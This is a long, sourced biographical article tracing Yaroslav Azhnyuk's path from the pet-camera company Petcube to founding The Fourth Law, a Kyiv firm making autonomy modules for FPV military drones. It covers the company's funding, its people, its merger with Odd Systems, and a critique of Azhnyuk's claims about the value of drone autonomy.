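# The founding of The Fourth Law: Yaroslav Azhnyuk's move from Petcube to military drone autonomy

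## Who is Yaroslav Azhnyuk, and what was Petcube?

The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, makes software and small onboard computers that let cheap military drones fly part of their mission without a pilot. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian entrepreneur who had run the pet-camera company Petcube for ten years, started The Fourth Law in late 2023 and became its chief executive. He announced the new company on LinkedIn in January 2024, with an autonomy module for FPV drones as its first product, according to AIN.UA's *Petcube's co-founder Yaroslav Azhnyuk is building a robotics company* (2024).

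An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot steers using live video from its camera. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, it usually carries an explosive. Azhnyuk put the price at about $500 in Stone's *In conversation with Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law* (2025). The pilot depends on a radio link, which hills, forests and buildings can block. Jamming, a part of electronic warfare, cuts the link with interference. Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over the last stretch of flight to a target a human has picked, so the drone can still reach it after losing the link near the end. In The Fourth Law's early system, the software covered the last 400 metres, according to TechUkraine's *Petcube Founder Shifts Focus to Military Tech*. It runs on an autonomy module, an add-on computer that takes over some of the pilot's tasks. The company's modules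 added roughly $70 to the cost of a drone in 2025, the Kyiv Independent reported.

### Before Petcube

Azhnyuk was born in Kyiv in 1989 and studied applied mathematics at Kyiv Polytechnic Institute from 2005 to 2011. In 2008, while still a student, he founded SM Digital, a social-media marketing agency for Ukrainian companies. Prodigi, a larger digital agency, bought it in 2010, and Azhnyuk headed Prodigi's social-media department until July 2012. His clients there included Microsoft, Unilever and the mobile operator Kyivstar. These dates come from the CV in his profile on Mentory, a mentoring site. The Tribune's February 2022 profile, *Yaroslav Azhnyuk*, gives the same sequence of events.

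Also in 2008 he co-founded Internet Initiatives, an NGO that promoted digital literacy in Ukraine and helped other NGOs use the internet. His CV lists him as its managing director until October 2018. By then he had been running a company from California for more than four years, so the post probably took up little of his time towards the end.

Azhnyuk later said that when he and his partners started Petcube, at 23, they had never dealt with hardware, set up production or sold anything in the United States.

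### A laser pointer for a chihuahua

In the spring of 2012 Alex Neskin, a former colleague of Azhnyuk's, fixed a laser pointer to a webcam in his rented Kyiv flat so that he could watch his chihuahua, Rocky, from work and move the red dot for it to chase. Rocky barked when alone, and the neighbours had complained. The Next Web's *Life after Kickstarter* (2014) reports that six months later Neskin had a business card reading "Founder and CTO of Petcube". By then Azhnyuk had joined as chief executive and Andrey Klen as designer.

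Azhnyuk was more interested in the pet market than in the camera itself. In an interview with the state news agency Ukrinform, *Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder and CEO of Petcube* (2019), he cited a 2011 essay in which the American investor Marc Andreessen argued that software would remake one industry after another. Azhnyuk thought this had not yet happened to pet goods, and that no pet brand was trusted the way Nike or Apple was. He intended the camera to be a sort of smartphone for pets. Once millions of animals were online, other businesses could sell services through the same platform.

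The first product was a four-inch aluminium cube with a wide-angle camera, a microphone, speakers and a low-intensity laser. The owner watched the video in a phone app and moved the laser with a joystick shown over the picture, as Baranskyi explained on Petcube's site. The founders offered it on the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter from 24 September to 5 November 2013, asking for $100,000. They raised $251,225 from 1,758 backers, according to *Petcube*, the campaign's page on the tracking site Kicktraq.

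Delivery was harder. The founders had planned to ship in May 2014, but Petcube postponed this to late summer for "technical reasons" and began shipping only in time for the year-end holidays, as Crowdfund Insider's *Petcube Begins Shipping Process For Its Kickstarter-Success Camera* reported. More than two years had passed between Neskin's webcam and the first shipments.

### What the hardware business involved

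Two months before the Kickstarter campaign, the founders had joined Haxlr8r, an accelerator (a short mentoring programme, usually with some funding) for hardware start-ups in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry. They finished the design there and began talking to factories, but the talks went badly. Neskin complained that nobody at the factories spoke English and that the interpreters claimed to understand when they did not. An attempt to manufacture in Ukraine also failed, according to the Kyiv Independent's *The story behind Petcube, the Ukrainian-founded, multimillion-dollar pet tech company*. A Ukrainian partner with experience of Chinese factories eventually helped set up production. This was probably the unnamed "European company" the founders had mentioned to The Next Web in 2014.

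They settled on contract manufacturing, in which one company designs the product and another company's factory builds it. The designer avoids the cost of a plant but is still responsible for everything that goes wrong in it. Klen recalled that a factory executive lost some of the tools in a game of mahjong, and that the first run of cubes had aluminium edges sharp enough to "slice a finger in two". Neskin pointed out that a programmer can try out a change at once, whereas a hardware team has to order components, wait for them, test them and then write software for them at several levels.

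Azhnyuk told AIN.UA (2019), a Ukrainian technology news site, that bringing out the first Petcube cost about $300,000 and that it sold up to 50,000 units. He thought the software protected the company from imitators. Petcube's engineers had written their own video-streaming system, which connected the phone directly to the camera instead of through a server, so the laser responded without noticeable lag. Because the camera was in people's homes, the company encrypted the traffic and paid Ukrainian hackers to try to break in.

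In that interview he put the staff at about 70. Fifty worked in Kyiv on development, design, marketing, support and logistics; 12 in San Francisco handled sales, finance and management; and four in Shenzhen oversaw production. That was a small production team for a company with hundreds of thousands of devices on the market. Petcube's staff had learned to specify a camera, buy parts for it, supervise another company's assembly line and ship the product abroad. They had not run their own factory, which matters because Azhnyuk later cites this experience as preparation for defence work.

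The cameras also became much cheaper. The original sold for $199, and by 2024 the best-selling model, the Petcube Cam, cost about $40.

### San Francisco and the investors

Azhnyuk moved to San Francisco in January 2014 to open an office, because most of Petcube's customers were in the United States. Protests against President Viktor Yanukovych were under way in Kyiv. Five years later, Azhnyuk told Ukrinform that he had felt he ought to go back, but had reasoned that a successful company would set an example for Ukrainians who believed nobody could make a living without stealing. He spoke of an "economic front" alongside the military and diplomatic ones.

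In early 2016 Petcube went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator that had earlier backed Airbnb and Dropbox. Y Combinator lists it in the Winter 2016 batch. Azhnyuk told Stone that Petcube was the first Ukrainian company the accelerator had accepted, but this is doubtful. GitLab (2015), which makes software for programmers to store and develop code together, had announced its place in the programme a year earlier. AIN.UA's *How the Ukrainian and Dutchman created a competitor to GitHub* (2018) recounts that one of GitLab's two founders was Dmytro Zaporozhets, an engineer educated in Kharkiv. The other was Dutch, so one can still call Petcube the first with an entirely Ukrainian founding team. But if a company's nationality depends on where it has its headquarters, Petcube does not qualify either, since Azhnyuk called it "a US company" in 2014.

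The money came in steps:

- A seed round of $1.1 million, led by the venture funds AVentures Capital and Almaz Capital, paid for expansion into American and Canadian shops, according to FinSMEs, a site that reports venture deals.
- A second round, which Petcube announced on 2 February 2016, brought $2.6 million from Almaz, AVentures and Y Combinator.
- The largest, $10 million from the same three and others, followed in October 2017. Wells (2017), in *Petcube Raises $10 Million in Series A Funding*, the company's own press release, put the total so far at $14 million.

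Later totals are higher. The Kyiv Independent reported more than $24 million in 2024, and a headline on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua quotes Azhnyuk as saying $25 million. The gap of about $10 million probably reflects smaller funding rounds after 2017. ONE's *Petcube*, an entry in a Spanish government database of start-ups, lists five of these rounds without amounts.

### From laser toy to image recognition

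Petcube bought PetBot, a Canadian maker of a treat-dispensing camera, in June 2017. It acquired PetBot's intellectual property and assets, but may have valued the company's founder, Misko Dzamba, more. Dzamba had worked on deep learning for drug discovery at the start-up Atomwise and was to head Petcube's artificial-intelligence team, according to *Connected Pet Leader Petcube Acquires PetBot, Creator of 'Selfie-Taking' Treat Camera* (Wells, 2017).

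Petcube introduced two new devices through a second Kickstarter campaign. Petcube Bites threw treats up to six feet on command. Wells's *Coming Home to Kickstarter For Our Newest Launch* describes Petcube Play as a redesign of the original, 58% smaller, with night vision and a new Wi-Fi antenna. The company also began charging between $5 and $25 a month for Petcube Care, a service that stored video online and later added discounts on pet insurance and dog walking.

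In January 2018 Petcube announced that its cameras could recognise pets. The software used computer vision with neural networks, which are programs that learn from many example images to sort what a camera sees. By March 2019, Azhnyuk told Ukrinform, it could tell cats, dogs and people apart and distinguish barking from meowing. He said he wanted it to spot abnormal behaviour, advise a visit to the vet and in time "give a voice" to animals. Five years later the Kyiv Independent reported that the company was still training a model to notice vomiting or odd tail-wagging.

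He also made a bold market forecast in the October 2017 press release, predicting that nearly 40 million households would use a connected pet device within five years. The forecast covered the whole industry, but Petcube considered itself the industry leader, and as of 2024 its own sales since 2012 were just under a million.

### The business in numbers, and the return to Kyiv

The company's worst years were 2018 and 2019. In *For the tamed ones*, a 2023 article in the Ukrainian business outlet Mind, published when Petcube finally began selling in Ukraine, the founders described reorganisations, lay-offs and trouble raising money. Costs fell, and the company was profitable from the second quarter of 2020. Andriy Kolodiuk, whose fund AVentures had invested in Petcube, credited the Care subscriptions with covering operating expenses. The pandemic disrupted shipping from China for several months,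 but Klen remembered demand surging later, when owners went back to work and left their animals at home.

Petcube reported over 100,000 device owners in 2017, and in 2019 Azhnyuk gave the number of cameras sold only as "hundreds of thousands". By 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent, the company had sold nearly one million products. In January 2025 Azhnyuk told Stone of "producing over a million cameras". These figures are consistent with one another, but they all seem to come from the company, and the last one counts cameras produced rather than sold. Counts of shops are less consistent. Petcube's press releases gave 2,500 in June 2017 and 5,000 that October, while Ukrinform reported just over 3,000 in 2019.

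Forbes published a valuation of $36–50 million for Petcube in 2021, as reported by dev.ua and repeated by TechUkraine. The data firm Dealroom had estimated €36–55 million in October 2017, which was somewhat more in dollars. Neither figure comes from a sale. If both are roughly right, Petcube was worth no more in 2021 than just after its largest funding round, which would fit a company that had spent two of those years cutting back.

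Azhnyuk told Stone that he had moved to San Francisco "for five years", and Stone dates his return to Kyiv to 2019. The Tribune listed him as based in San Francisco in February 2022, but its profile draws on older articles and LinkedIn. DroneXL (2026) reports that he divided his time between the two cities before the invasion, which is consistent with a home in Kyiv and a head office in California.

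By then he had two other businesses. Ozero, also written O0, is a design studio that he and others from the Petcube team set up in February 2019 to do product design and branding for outside clients. Fuel Finance manages the books of small companies, with software that turns their accounts into forecasts and cash-flow reports. Alyona Mysko founded it, and Azhnyuk joined as a partner with the title of co-founder after finding that it solved a problem he had struggled with at Petcube. His CV lists his start date there as October 2020, but the interviewer in TechUkraine's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a President and a Chairman of the Board at PetCube* gave it as December 2021. He worked there part-time, and running Petcube remained his main job until the war led him to give it up.

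## Why did Azhnyuk leave consumer technology for drone autonomy?

Azhnyuk stopped running Petcube in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion, but did not settle on drone autonomy until late 2023. In between, he lobbied American politicians, promoted Ukrainian goods abroad and helped set up institutions for other people's defence start-ups. Later profiles tend to present the move from Petcube to drone autonomy as a single decision.

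### The invasion and the resignation

On the evening of 23 February 2022, Azhnyuk and his fiancée flew home to Kyiv from Lviv. Bombs fell on Kyiv about eight hours later. In *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, a Latent Space podcast interview recorded in April 2026, he said his family had a plan for an invasion and spent 17 hours driving west. He resolved that day to fight back with everything he could, but it did not occur to him that he would make weapons.

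According to The New York Times' *He Made a Gadget to Amuse Pets* (2026), Azhnyuk decided on the day of the invasion to step down as chief executive and work on Ukraine's defence. DroneXL, retelling that profile, wrongly wrote that he stepped down that day. His Mentory CV lists him as chief executive for nine years and 11 months from August 2012, so he still had the job in the summer of 2022. AIN.UA reported his resignation that September.

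In the autumn of 2022, Azhnyuk told TechUkraine that he had led Petcube for ten years and had been looking for a successor for some time. He called the war the "tipping point" because he felt he could do more for the country without Petcube's daily business. A couple of months before the invasion, the company had begun to discuss training a deputy for each critical post in case something happened to the person in it. Anastasia Kukhar, the sales director, prepared to be second-in-command before Azhnyuk made what he called the final decision. This suggests that he resolved to help on the first day of the invasion and realized only later that he would have to leave his job to do so, though he may have decided to leave in February and taken until September to hand over.

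Petcube announced that Kukhar would become chief executive and that Azhnyuk would take the new post of president while remaining chairman of the board. He expected to stay "pretty hands-on". Although he did not leave in order to build drones, he was "seriously considering spending some time on defense-related projects", among other ways to contribute to the war effort.

Some later articles get Azhnyuk's title wrong. Mezha.Media's *Yaroslav Azhniuk has announced the launch of Petcube Tracker* (2024) calls him Petcube's CEO, as does the introduction to an interview AIN.UA published in July 2024. By then Kukhar had been CEO for well over a year, and The Kyiv Independent quotes her as chief executive. The mistake is understandable because Azhnyuk still announced Petcube's products himself, including the dog tracker. But in the AIN.UA interview, he said other people were leading the businesses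 he had founded earlier.

### Lobbying, Brave1 and Telegram

Azhnyuk's work in the first months of the war was improvised. Stone, who phoned him when the invasion began, describes him as central to the technology sector's response, which ranged from producing propaganda to helping refugees find a way out. One of his projects, Keyboard Resistance, was an open call for Ukrainians who were not fighting to tell people abroad what was happening and press foreign politicians for what Ukraine needed.

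In April 2022 he and Andriy Klen, his Petcube co-founder, launched Spend With Ukraine, a website that shows foreign shoppers products from Ukrainian companies. Azhnyuk told TechUkraine that the BBC, the Guardian and CNN had covered it and that it had led to confirmed purchases, though he gave no sales figure. President Volodymyr Zelensky awarded Azhnyuk the Order of Merit, third class, that autumn, before he had a weapons company. Stone connects the award mainly with Spend With Ukraine, which was civilian work. Petcube's logistics team ran the volunteering, and employees could give part of their salaries to a fund for military units.

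Azhnyuk and some friends also contacted American senators and members of Congress to ask for weapons. He told Stone that they liked to think they had influenced the 2022 Lend-Lease Act "in some tiny way". The act was meant to let the United States lend or lease arms to Ukraine with less bureaucracy. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, Senator John Cornyn had introduced the bill on 19 January 2022, five weeks before the invasion. The Senate passed it unanimously on 6 April, after reports of the killings in Bucha, and the House followed by 417 votes to 10. With majorities this large, a few entrepreneurs probably made no difference. The United States never used the act, and Azhnyuk later said that it had not worked as expected.

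His work on institutions led more directly to his later business. In 2022 he started a hub to put Ukrainian defence inventors in touch with investors, the government and the army. Late that year he found that a couple of other groups were trying to do the same. The efforts merged into what became Brave1, the government body that now connects defence start-ups with the army, the state and investors. He also says he belonged to a group that helped to start D3, a fund that invests in Ukrainian defence companies and whose best-known backer is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Both claims come from Azhnyuk, who describes himself as one of several people involved in each case and does not say how large his part was, so "co-founder of Brave1" would be too strong. Through this work he would have seen what other defence start-ups were building and who was paying for it.

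Azhnyuk also campaigned against the messaging app Telegram. He wrote columns for Ukrainska Pravda and the Kyiv Independent about its possible ties to the Kremlin, and a group chat about them grew into a campaign called Kremlingram, which launched a website in the autumn of 2023. He told AIN.UA that the app was a Trojan horse in the pockets of 70% of Ukrainians. He argued that Telegram stores messages on its servers without encryption that would stop the company from reading them, so users have no proof that nobody else reads them. He admitted that he did not know what access the Russian authorities had. He opposed blocking the app overnight because Ukrainians used it for official announcements and to raise money for FPV drones, and he wanted the state to move people off it in stages.

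The website appeared at about the time he was starting The Fourth Law, so he had not yet set aside his other work to focus on drones. By July 2024 he had, and was spending about 70 hours a week on The Fourth Law and at least four on Odd Systems, the sister company that made thermal cameras and FPV drones.

### The reasons he gives

All of Azhnyuk's explanations date from after the decision, and he stresses different things to different interviewers. He cites duty to his country most consistently. He used the word "duty" with Stone in January 2025, and in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) he recalled thinking that he had to "move on from Petcube and do something to protect my country". He told The New York Times that as a boy scout he had sworn to defend Ukraine. He had avoided the military training that Ukrainian students normally took alongside their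 degrees, and he told Latent Space that he had known nothing about weapons. Before starting the company, he asked himself whether he was ready to make things that people would use to kill. The occupation of Bucha and the abduction of Ukrainian children convinced him that it would be immoral not to fight back.

Duty explains why Azhnyuk left Petcube, but he could also have served Ukraine by making radios or armour. The rapid spread of drones in 2023 drew him to them. He told Stone that Ukraine made about 1,000 FPV drones a month for military use in January 2023 and more than 100,000 a month a year later. By early 2024, he said, drones caused up to 80% of casualties and losses along the front, where artillery had once caused about 90%. He acknowledged that Ukraine was short of shells then, which must have raised the drones' share. Their price alone would have attracted a man who had spent ten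 years selling cheap electronics. A $500 drone could destroy a tank worth $2 million to $5 million, while a single shot from a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, cost about $100,000.

He also saw that software could improve these aircraft after they left the factory. He told Latent Space that no army had ever been able to give all its soldiers better equipment overnight, and compared a software update to sending every Roman legionary a new helmet. The founders had at first joked about a military Petcube with lasers strong enough to zap Russian troops, according to The New York Times. By 2023, Azhnyuk had concluded that the war would last and that a new arms race was beginning. He decided to start a technology company because that was what he knew how to do.

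Azhnyuk chose to work on the loss of drones in flight. The New York Times reports that about 90% of them crash instead of hitting a target, because jamming blocks the video or because they fly out of radio range. DroneXL had earlier reported a figure nearer 80% and points out that both come from small battlefield samples. Terrain can also block the signal, most likely as the drone descends towards its target, when the pilot most needs the video. Azhnyuk also listed mechanical faults, explosives that fail to go off and pilots who lose their way, which terminal guidance cannot fix. *The Fourth Law*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, quotes him as telling the military news site Militarnyi in 2024 that terminal guidance systems let drones reach targets 50 to 90 kilometres away and beyond. A few months later he gave Stone a range of 20 to 30 kilometres for simple FPV drones, so the larger figure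 was probably a hope for other aircraft or later models.

Instead of relying on autonomy, a drone can trail an optical fibre that keeps it connected to its pilot regardless of jamming or terrain. Azhnyuk objects that the cable is heavy, which limits the drone's range, and that AI data centre construction raised the cable's price from about $4 to $32 a kilometre in early 2026. The price rise came too late to influence his 2023 decision, but the weight could have influenced it.

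With foreign interviewers, he talks more about the danger of falling behind. He told Stone that Russia, Iran and China were ahead of most Western democracies in drone warfare, and that without more investment the horrors of Bucha and Mariupol could reach most of continental Europe within 10 to 15 years. When The New York Times raised the Red Cross's objections to strikes without full human control, he answered that "we could literally regulate ourselves to death". He told Latent Space that Ukraine had made four million FPV drones in 2025 and that China could make four billion, but did not explain how he arrived at the second figure. In these interviews he is arguing for Western governments to spend money as much as he is recalling why he changed career.

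Azhnyuk also had a commercial reason. In July 2024 he told AIN.UA that two long trends, smaller and more efficient chips and better neural networks, were converging and would produce autonomous robots. He expected these robots to replace people completely in several kinds of work within ten years, and to change transport and agriculture as the internet had changed access to information. He said he had entered the field for this reason and to defend Ukraine and the West. With Petcube, too, he had picked an industry that he thought software was about to remake. FPV drones were a good place to start because, by his reckoning, no other kind of robot existed in such numbers.

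### The 10,000-times argument

Azhnyuk made his most precise case for autonomy in January 2025, a year after announcing the company. He told Stone that full autonomy, meaning a drone that flies the whole mission without a pilot, would make one FPV drone 10,000 times more useful, a number he reached by multiplying four gains.

| What changes | Without autonomy | With full autonomy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
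| People able to operate a drone | under 10,000 trained pilots | 1,000,000, as many as can use a rifle | 100 times |
| Precision | about 10% | 50% to 90% | 5 to 9 times |
| Missions per drone | 1, since the drone destroys itself | 10, since it drops a bomb and returns | 10 times |
| Jamming and terrain | drones lose their link | drones need no link | at least 2 times |

The multiplication is correct. It gives 100 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 10,000 with precision at 50%, and 18,000 with precision at 90%. Azhnyuk described the gain in precision as "half an order of magnitude", a factor of about 3.2, which lowers the product to roughly 6,300. He was only estimating the order of magnitude, so 10,000 is a fair summary of his assumptions.

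Those assumptions may not describe a single drone, because making a hundred times as many people able to fly it would not make it a hundred times as useful. More operators help only if there are drones waiting for someone to fly them, and Azhnyuk's own figures suggest there were not. He put production at about 200,000 a month, which is 20 each for 10,000 pilots and fewer than one a day each even for 7,000. A flight to the target takes about half an hour, so pilots probably had time to fly more drones than they received. With a million operators, each would have received one drone every five months.

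The averages leave out that pilots need rest and wait for targets and weather. A unit at a dangerous point on the front may well run out of pilots before it runs out of drones, and training a new pilot takes a couple of months. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* also presents autonomy as a way to offset Ukraine's shortage of manpower. If each drone flew ten missions, the same 10,000 pilots would each have to fly six or seven a day, so pilots could become the limit later. It is unclear that they were the limit in early 2025. Without the factor for operators, the gain per drone is between about 63 and 180 times.

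Even that probably counts the benefit of overcoming jamming and terrain twice. Precision was 10% partly because they brought drones down, so a rise to 50% or more already includes much of that benefit. The separate doubling makes sense only if it represents targets that pilots could not attempt before. The ten missions are optimistic too, because a drone has to survive the trip back and save enough battery for it.

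Azhnyuk later reached the same figure of 10,000 with a different calculation. On Latent Space he multiplied 100 times as many users by 10 times the success rate and 10 times the use of each drone, and did not count jamming as a separate gain. A tenfold rise from a 10% success rate would mean that every mission succeeded, which he had told Stone was impossible. He was still using the figure with NPR in October 2026.

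Most of these gains also depended on a product that did not yet exist. In July 2025 Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that he expected only individual demonstrations of full autonomy by the end of the year. Terminal guidance, which the company was already selling, still needs a trained pilot for nearly the whole flight, and on an ordinary FPV drone that flight still ends in a single explosion. The remaining gains are precision and resistance to jamming. Azhnyuk's best evidence for these comes from a soldier with the call sign Grom, whose success rate rose from 20% to 71% with terminal guidance alone. DroneXL reports a rise from 20% to 80% in preliminary data from a brigade. Neither figure comes from a controlled trial, and both could reflect better pilots or easier targets.

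A gain of that size would still have justified the company. At $500 a drone and a 20% success rate, each successful strike costs $2,500 in drones. A $70 autonomy module that raises the rate to 71% lowers that cost to about $800.

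## How was The Fourth Law set up, and who was in it?

Azhnyuk began work on The Fourth Law around November 2023 and paid for it alone until the following summer. The company names no other founder. Around the same time, he and several partners, some of them from Petcube, started Odd Systems to make cameras and drones. The two companies worked side by side until they merged in December 2026.

### The first months

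TechUkraine dates Azhnyuk's move into defence technology to November 2023. That fits his public announcement, since AIN.UA reported on 15 January 2024 that work had begun "a couple of months ago". Accounts that date the company to 2024 probably use the date of the announcement.

In July 2025, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* credited the company's products to "several years of R&D", although the company was only about 20 months old. Azhnyuk said in his announcement that he had followed drone autonomy for a year and a half, which dates his interest to the summer of 2022, when he was still running Petcube. That was three years before the article, but The Fourth Law did not exist for nearly half of that time.

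Shortly before the announcement, Azhnyuk spoke to about two dozen teams and specialists already working on drone autonomy. Mezha.Media's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk launches The Fourth Law* quotes a Facebook post in which he wrote that a few had done good work but much remained to be done. Six months later he told AIN.UA that defence start-ups often had engineers but nobody to talk to the soldiers who would use the product, or had nobody who could build a business. He had done both jobs at Petcube, so he needed engineers.

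The Facebook post advertised full-time jobs at market pay for a robotics engineer, a computer vision engineer, and an FPV pilot who would also manage operations. Applicants wrote to Azhnyuk's own email address. The company was probably still very small if its chief executive sorted the applications and one person could both fly the drones and run operations.

Azhnyuk chose an autonomy module for FPV drones as the first product, calling it one of the defence forces' urgent needs. Other manufacturers could fit it to their existing drones, so The Fourth Law could start selling before it had an aircraft of its own. By July 2024 it was supplying terminal guidance to clients and had begun a trial integration with an American drone maker. Some clients bought finished modules, while others paid for the right to produce them, an arrangement Azhnyuk called a franchise. TechUkraine reports in an undated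 article that the system worked with more than 30 drone models but that the company had no government contracts yet. Its early customers therefore seem to have been mostly other drone makers.

### Who paid for it

Azhnyuk told AIN.UA on 5 July 2024 that he had been the only investor from the start and that the company had attracted some outside money "in the last month". This puts the first outside investment in about June 2024. He was also paying for Odd Systems out of his savings.

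A year later, on 15 July 2025, the company announced what Resilience Media's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Raises Funding in Its Quest for Autonomy* (2025) called its "first outside funding". This was probably the same fundraising described in the earlier interview, although the two statements seem to conflict. According to Vestbee's *Ukraine's The Fourth Law raises funding* (2025), Azhnyuk told Forbes Ukraine that the money came from a rolling round, in which investors join one at a time, and that the round had begun more than a year earlier with American backers. He had also told Stone in January 2025 that the company had already raised "a decent amount of capital", so some of the money had arrived long before the July announcement.

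The investors signed SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. This suits a rolling round because the company does not have to agree a share price with each new investor. Europeans and North Americans contributed roughly equal amounts. Azhnyuk said he contributed more than $500,000 "in cash and services", but did not say how much was cash.

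Raising money took Azhnyuk much less effort than it had at Petcube, where he spent "months and years" looking for investors. For The Fourth Law, he searched actively for about 20 days and then dealt with investors who approached him. Even so, he called funding for defence start-ups across the market "ridiculously low".

Scroll.media's *Yaroslav Azhnyuk's The Fourth Law Attracts Investment* reported that the company would not disclose the amount invested or its valuation. According to Resilience Media, Azhnyuk often said that total foreign direct investment in Ukrainian start-ups building defence products was about the same as what Petcube alone had raised, roughly $24 million. If he was right, The Fourth Law's foreign funding by mid-2025 must have been well below that, since the total included every other company in the field.

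Two of the investors soon became known. Double Tap Investments, a Finnish-Ukrainian firm, confirmed in July that it had taken part. The other was 1991 Ventures, a London fund that the Ukrainians Denis and Viktor Gursky founded in 2024, according to Scroll.media's *Two Investors in Yaroslav Azhnyuk’s The Fourth Law Revealed* (2025). It was only the fund's second defence investment. The company had said that its backers came from the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Finland and Spain. That list omits Britain, so it may have been incomplete, or the London fund may have joined late.

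Azhnyuk and his investors had different reasons for keeping quiet. Azhnyuk cited security, telling AIN.UA that Ukrainian drone companies had to keep some things secret because "too much information can harm". He was also guarded about the product, describing strikes in the same interview as the "last-mile delivery" of "sensitive cargo". Scroll.media reported that some investors preferred to remain private. Neither reason fully explains why the company withheld the total. Disclosing it would not have identified anyone, though it might have helped Russia or a competitor estimate how much the company could produce.

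The company was more open about its next investor. In February 2026 it announced a strategic investment from Axon, the American company best known for Taser stun guns and police body cameras. A strategic investor usually wants to work with the company as well as profit from its shares. Militarnyi's *The Fourth Law Attracts Axon Investment to Advance AI Drone Solutions* reports that the money was for research and development, above all on autonomous defence against drones. The two companies met through Brave1, which Azhnyuk had helped to start.

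### The people

Scroll.media says Azhnyuk founded the company "alongside a team of engineers, scientists, drone operators, and veterans", but names none of them. Azhnyuk asked for secrecy about investors and clients, and that probably extends to the engineers, since Russia would have an obvious interest in the people who write guidance software for Ukrainian drones.

The specialists whose names are public joined much later. Volodymyr Kubytskyi, the former AI director of the Ukrainian software company MacPaw, arrived in the winter of 2025–26 and was soon recruiting others, according to dev.ua's *Miltech startup The Fourth Law is looking for machine learning specialists*. In September 2026, dev.ua reported that the company had appointed Yevhen Kovalevskyi, who had spent more than 15 years at LetyShops, a cashback service for online shoppers. Both came from civilian technology companies, as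 Azhnyuk had. Neither can have helped develop the first module, which was in use well before they joined.

Job advertisements give some idea of how fast The Fourth Law and Odd Systems grew. The Fourth Law had three openings in January 2024. A year later, the two companies together had 15, including posts for an accountant, a recruiter and a tender specialist, according to dev.ua's *There wouldn’t be enough fingers to list all our vacancies*. By February 2026 there were 200, half of them in production, as dev.ua's *Someday you will be able to proudly answer your children* reported. Vacancies may be a poor guide to how many people a company employs, particularly in a country at war. In July 2024 Azhnyuk was still trying to get his employees exempted from mobilisation, though he expected to settle the matter soon.

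### What Odd Systems took from Petcube

While he was setting up The Fourth Law, Azhnyuk was trying to persuade his Petcube partners to go into defence. He told Stone he had argued that at Petcube they had learned to buy parts, organise mass production and ship goods across borders. The army lacked these skills, which it needed to get FPV drones and other electronics in very large numbers. He did not mention Petcube's image-recognition software, although it was closer to The Fourth Law's work than anything else Petcube had made.

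The result was Odd Systems. Azhnyuk called himself "one of the core founders and investors" and said he had four partners there, whom he did not name. In the Latent Space interview he described his co-founders as his "Petcube co-founders, partners, and friends", so some of them may never have worked at Petcube. Petcube had its own chief executive and was still releasing pet products in 2024, so *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) overstates the change when it says that the team behind Petcube "switched from pet cameras to battlefield cameras".

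Azhnyuk announced Odd Systems on 15 February 2024, a month after The Fourth Law, as a maker of "sports" drones. He wrote that thousands of Ukrainians had taken up FPV racing, that tracks were appearing across the country and that he and his friends from Petcube could not help joining in. This was a joke about the war, and AIN.Capital (2024) put "sport" in quotation marks, but five months later the introduction to AIN.UA's interview still called the company a manufacturer of racing drones.

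The announcement offered a thermal camera for night flying at $270, with a promise that the price would fall to a fraction of that. Petcube's cameras had also become much cheaper over the years. Odd Systems released its first thermal camera that autumn. Azhnyuk told Stone that it cost less and did more than Chinese cameras of the same class, but he gave no comparison to support this.

Petcube had never run its own factory, so its experience did not cover all the work at Odd Systems, which advertised for drone assemblers and an operations director at its launch.

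At first, The Fourth Law wrote the guidance system and Odd Systems made the Stus-7, an FPV drone designed to work with it. Customers could buy the drone with the module already installed. This division of work became less clear as both companies grew. By July 2025, The Fourth Law was selling a drone under its own name, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. By April 2026, Odd Systems was earning more than 80% of its revenue from cameras and video systems. It used its own drones mainly to test new equipment, according to dev.ua's *80% of revenue is not drones*.

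### Who ran Odd Systems?

Azhnyuk told AIN.UA in July 2024 that hired managers ran Odd Systems most of the time, and he told Stone in January 2025, "I'm not running this company". However, dev.ua reported in April 2026, citing Forbes Ukraine, that Roman Medvediev had replaced Azhnyuk as the company's chief executive in October 2025. The company did not announce the change at the time.

The job advertisements suggest an explanation. Odd Systems was looking for a chief executive when it launched in February 2024. In January 2025, the same month as the interview with Stone, Azhnyuk was advertising for a "CEO for a manufacturing business". The advertisement did not name the business, but Odd Systems was the manufacturer of the two companies. It probably had no permanent chief executive for almost two years, so Azhnyuk held the title while the managers did the daily work. He may instead have taken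 over between January and October 2025, perhaps because a manager left. Either way, he could truthfully tell Stone that he was not running the company, and Forbes Ukraine could be right that Medvediev replaced him.

Medvediev came from outside Petcube. He had worked at SCM, a large Ukrainian industrial group; Creatio, a business-software company; and EOS Data Analytics, which analyses satellite images. His task was to make The Fourth Law more efficient, expand production and prepare it to sell abroad. Azhnyuk kept a say in the main decisions.

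### The merger

By spring 2026, Azhnyuk was describing the two companies as one group with three business units, for cameras, autonomy and drones. He told Latent Space that the companies were "getting closer and closer together" and would probably merge. They already shared a sales strategy, and about 200 drone manufacturers used their products.

He announced the merger on 1 December 2026 at the European Defense Summit, run by the defence publication Tectonic. The combined company kept the name The Fourth Law and began to retire the Odd Systems brand, though the cameras kept their product names. Azhnyuk became chief executive of the whole company and Medvediev took charge of the camera business, according to *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію*, a report on the Ukrainian computing site Компьютерное Обозрение. Ihor Nakonechnyi remained head of Project Foundation, which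 the two companies had set up in October to make thermal sensors in Europe and the United States.

Both companies said demand for their products exceeded what they could make. They hoped that pooling staff and money would let them increase production faster, pay for larger projects such as the sensor factories, and get better terms from suppliers. Medvediev also said a single company could tune its cameras more closely to the autonomy software. Customers would keep dealing with the same teams, so the merger probably changed the companies' finances and ownership more than their daily work.

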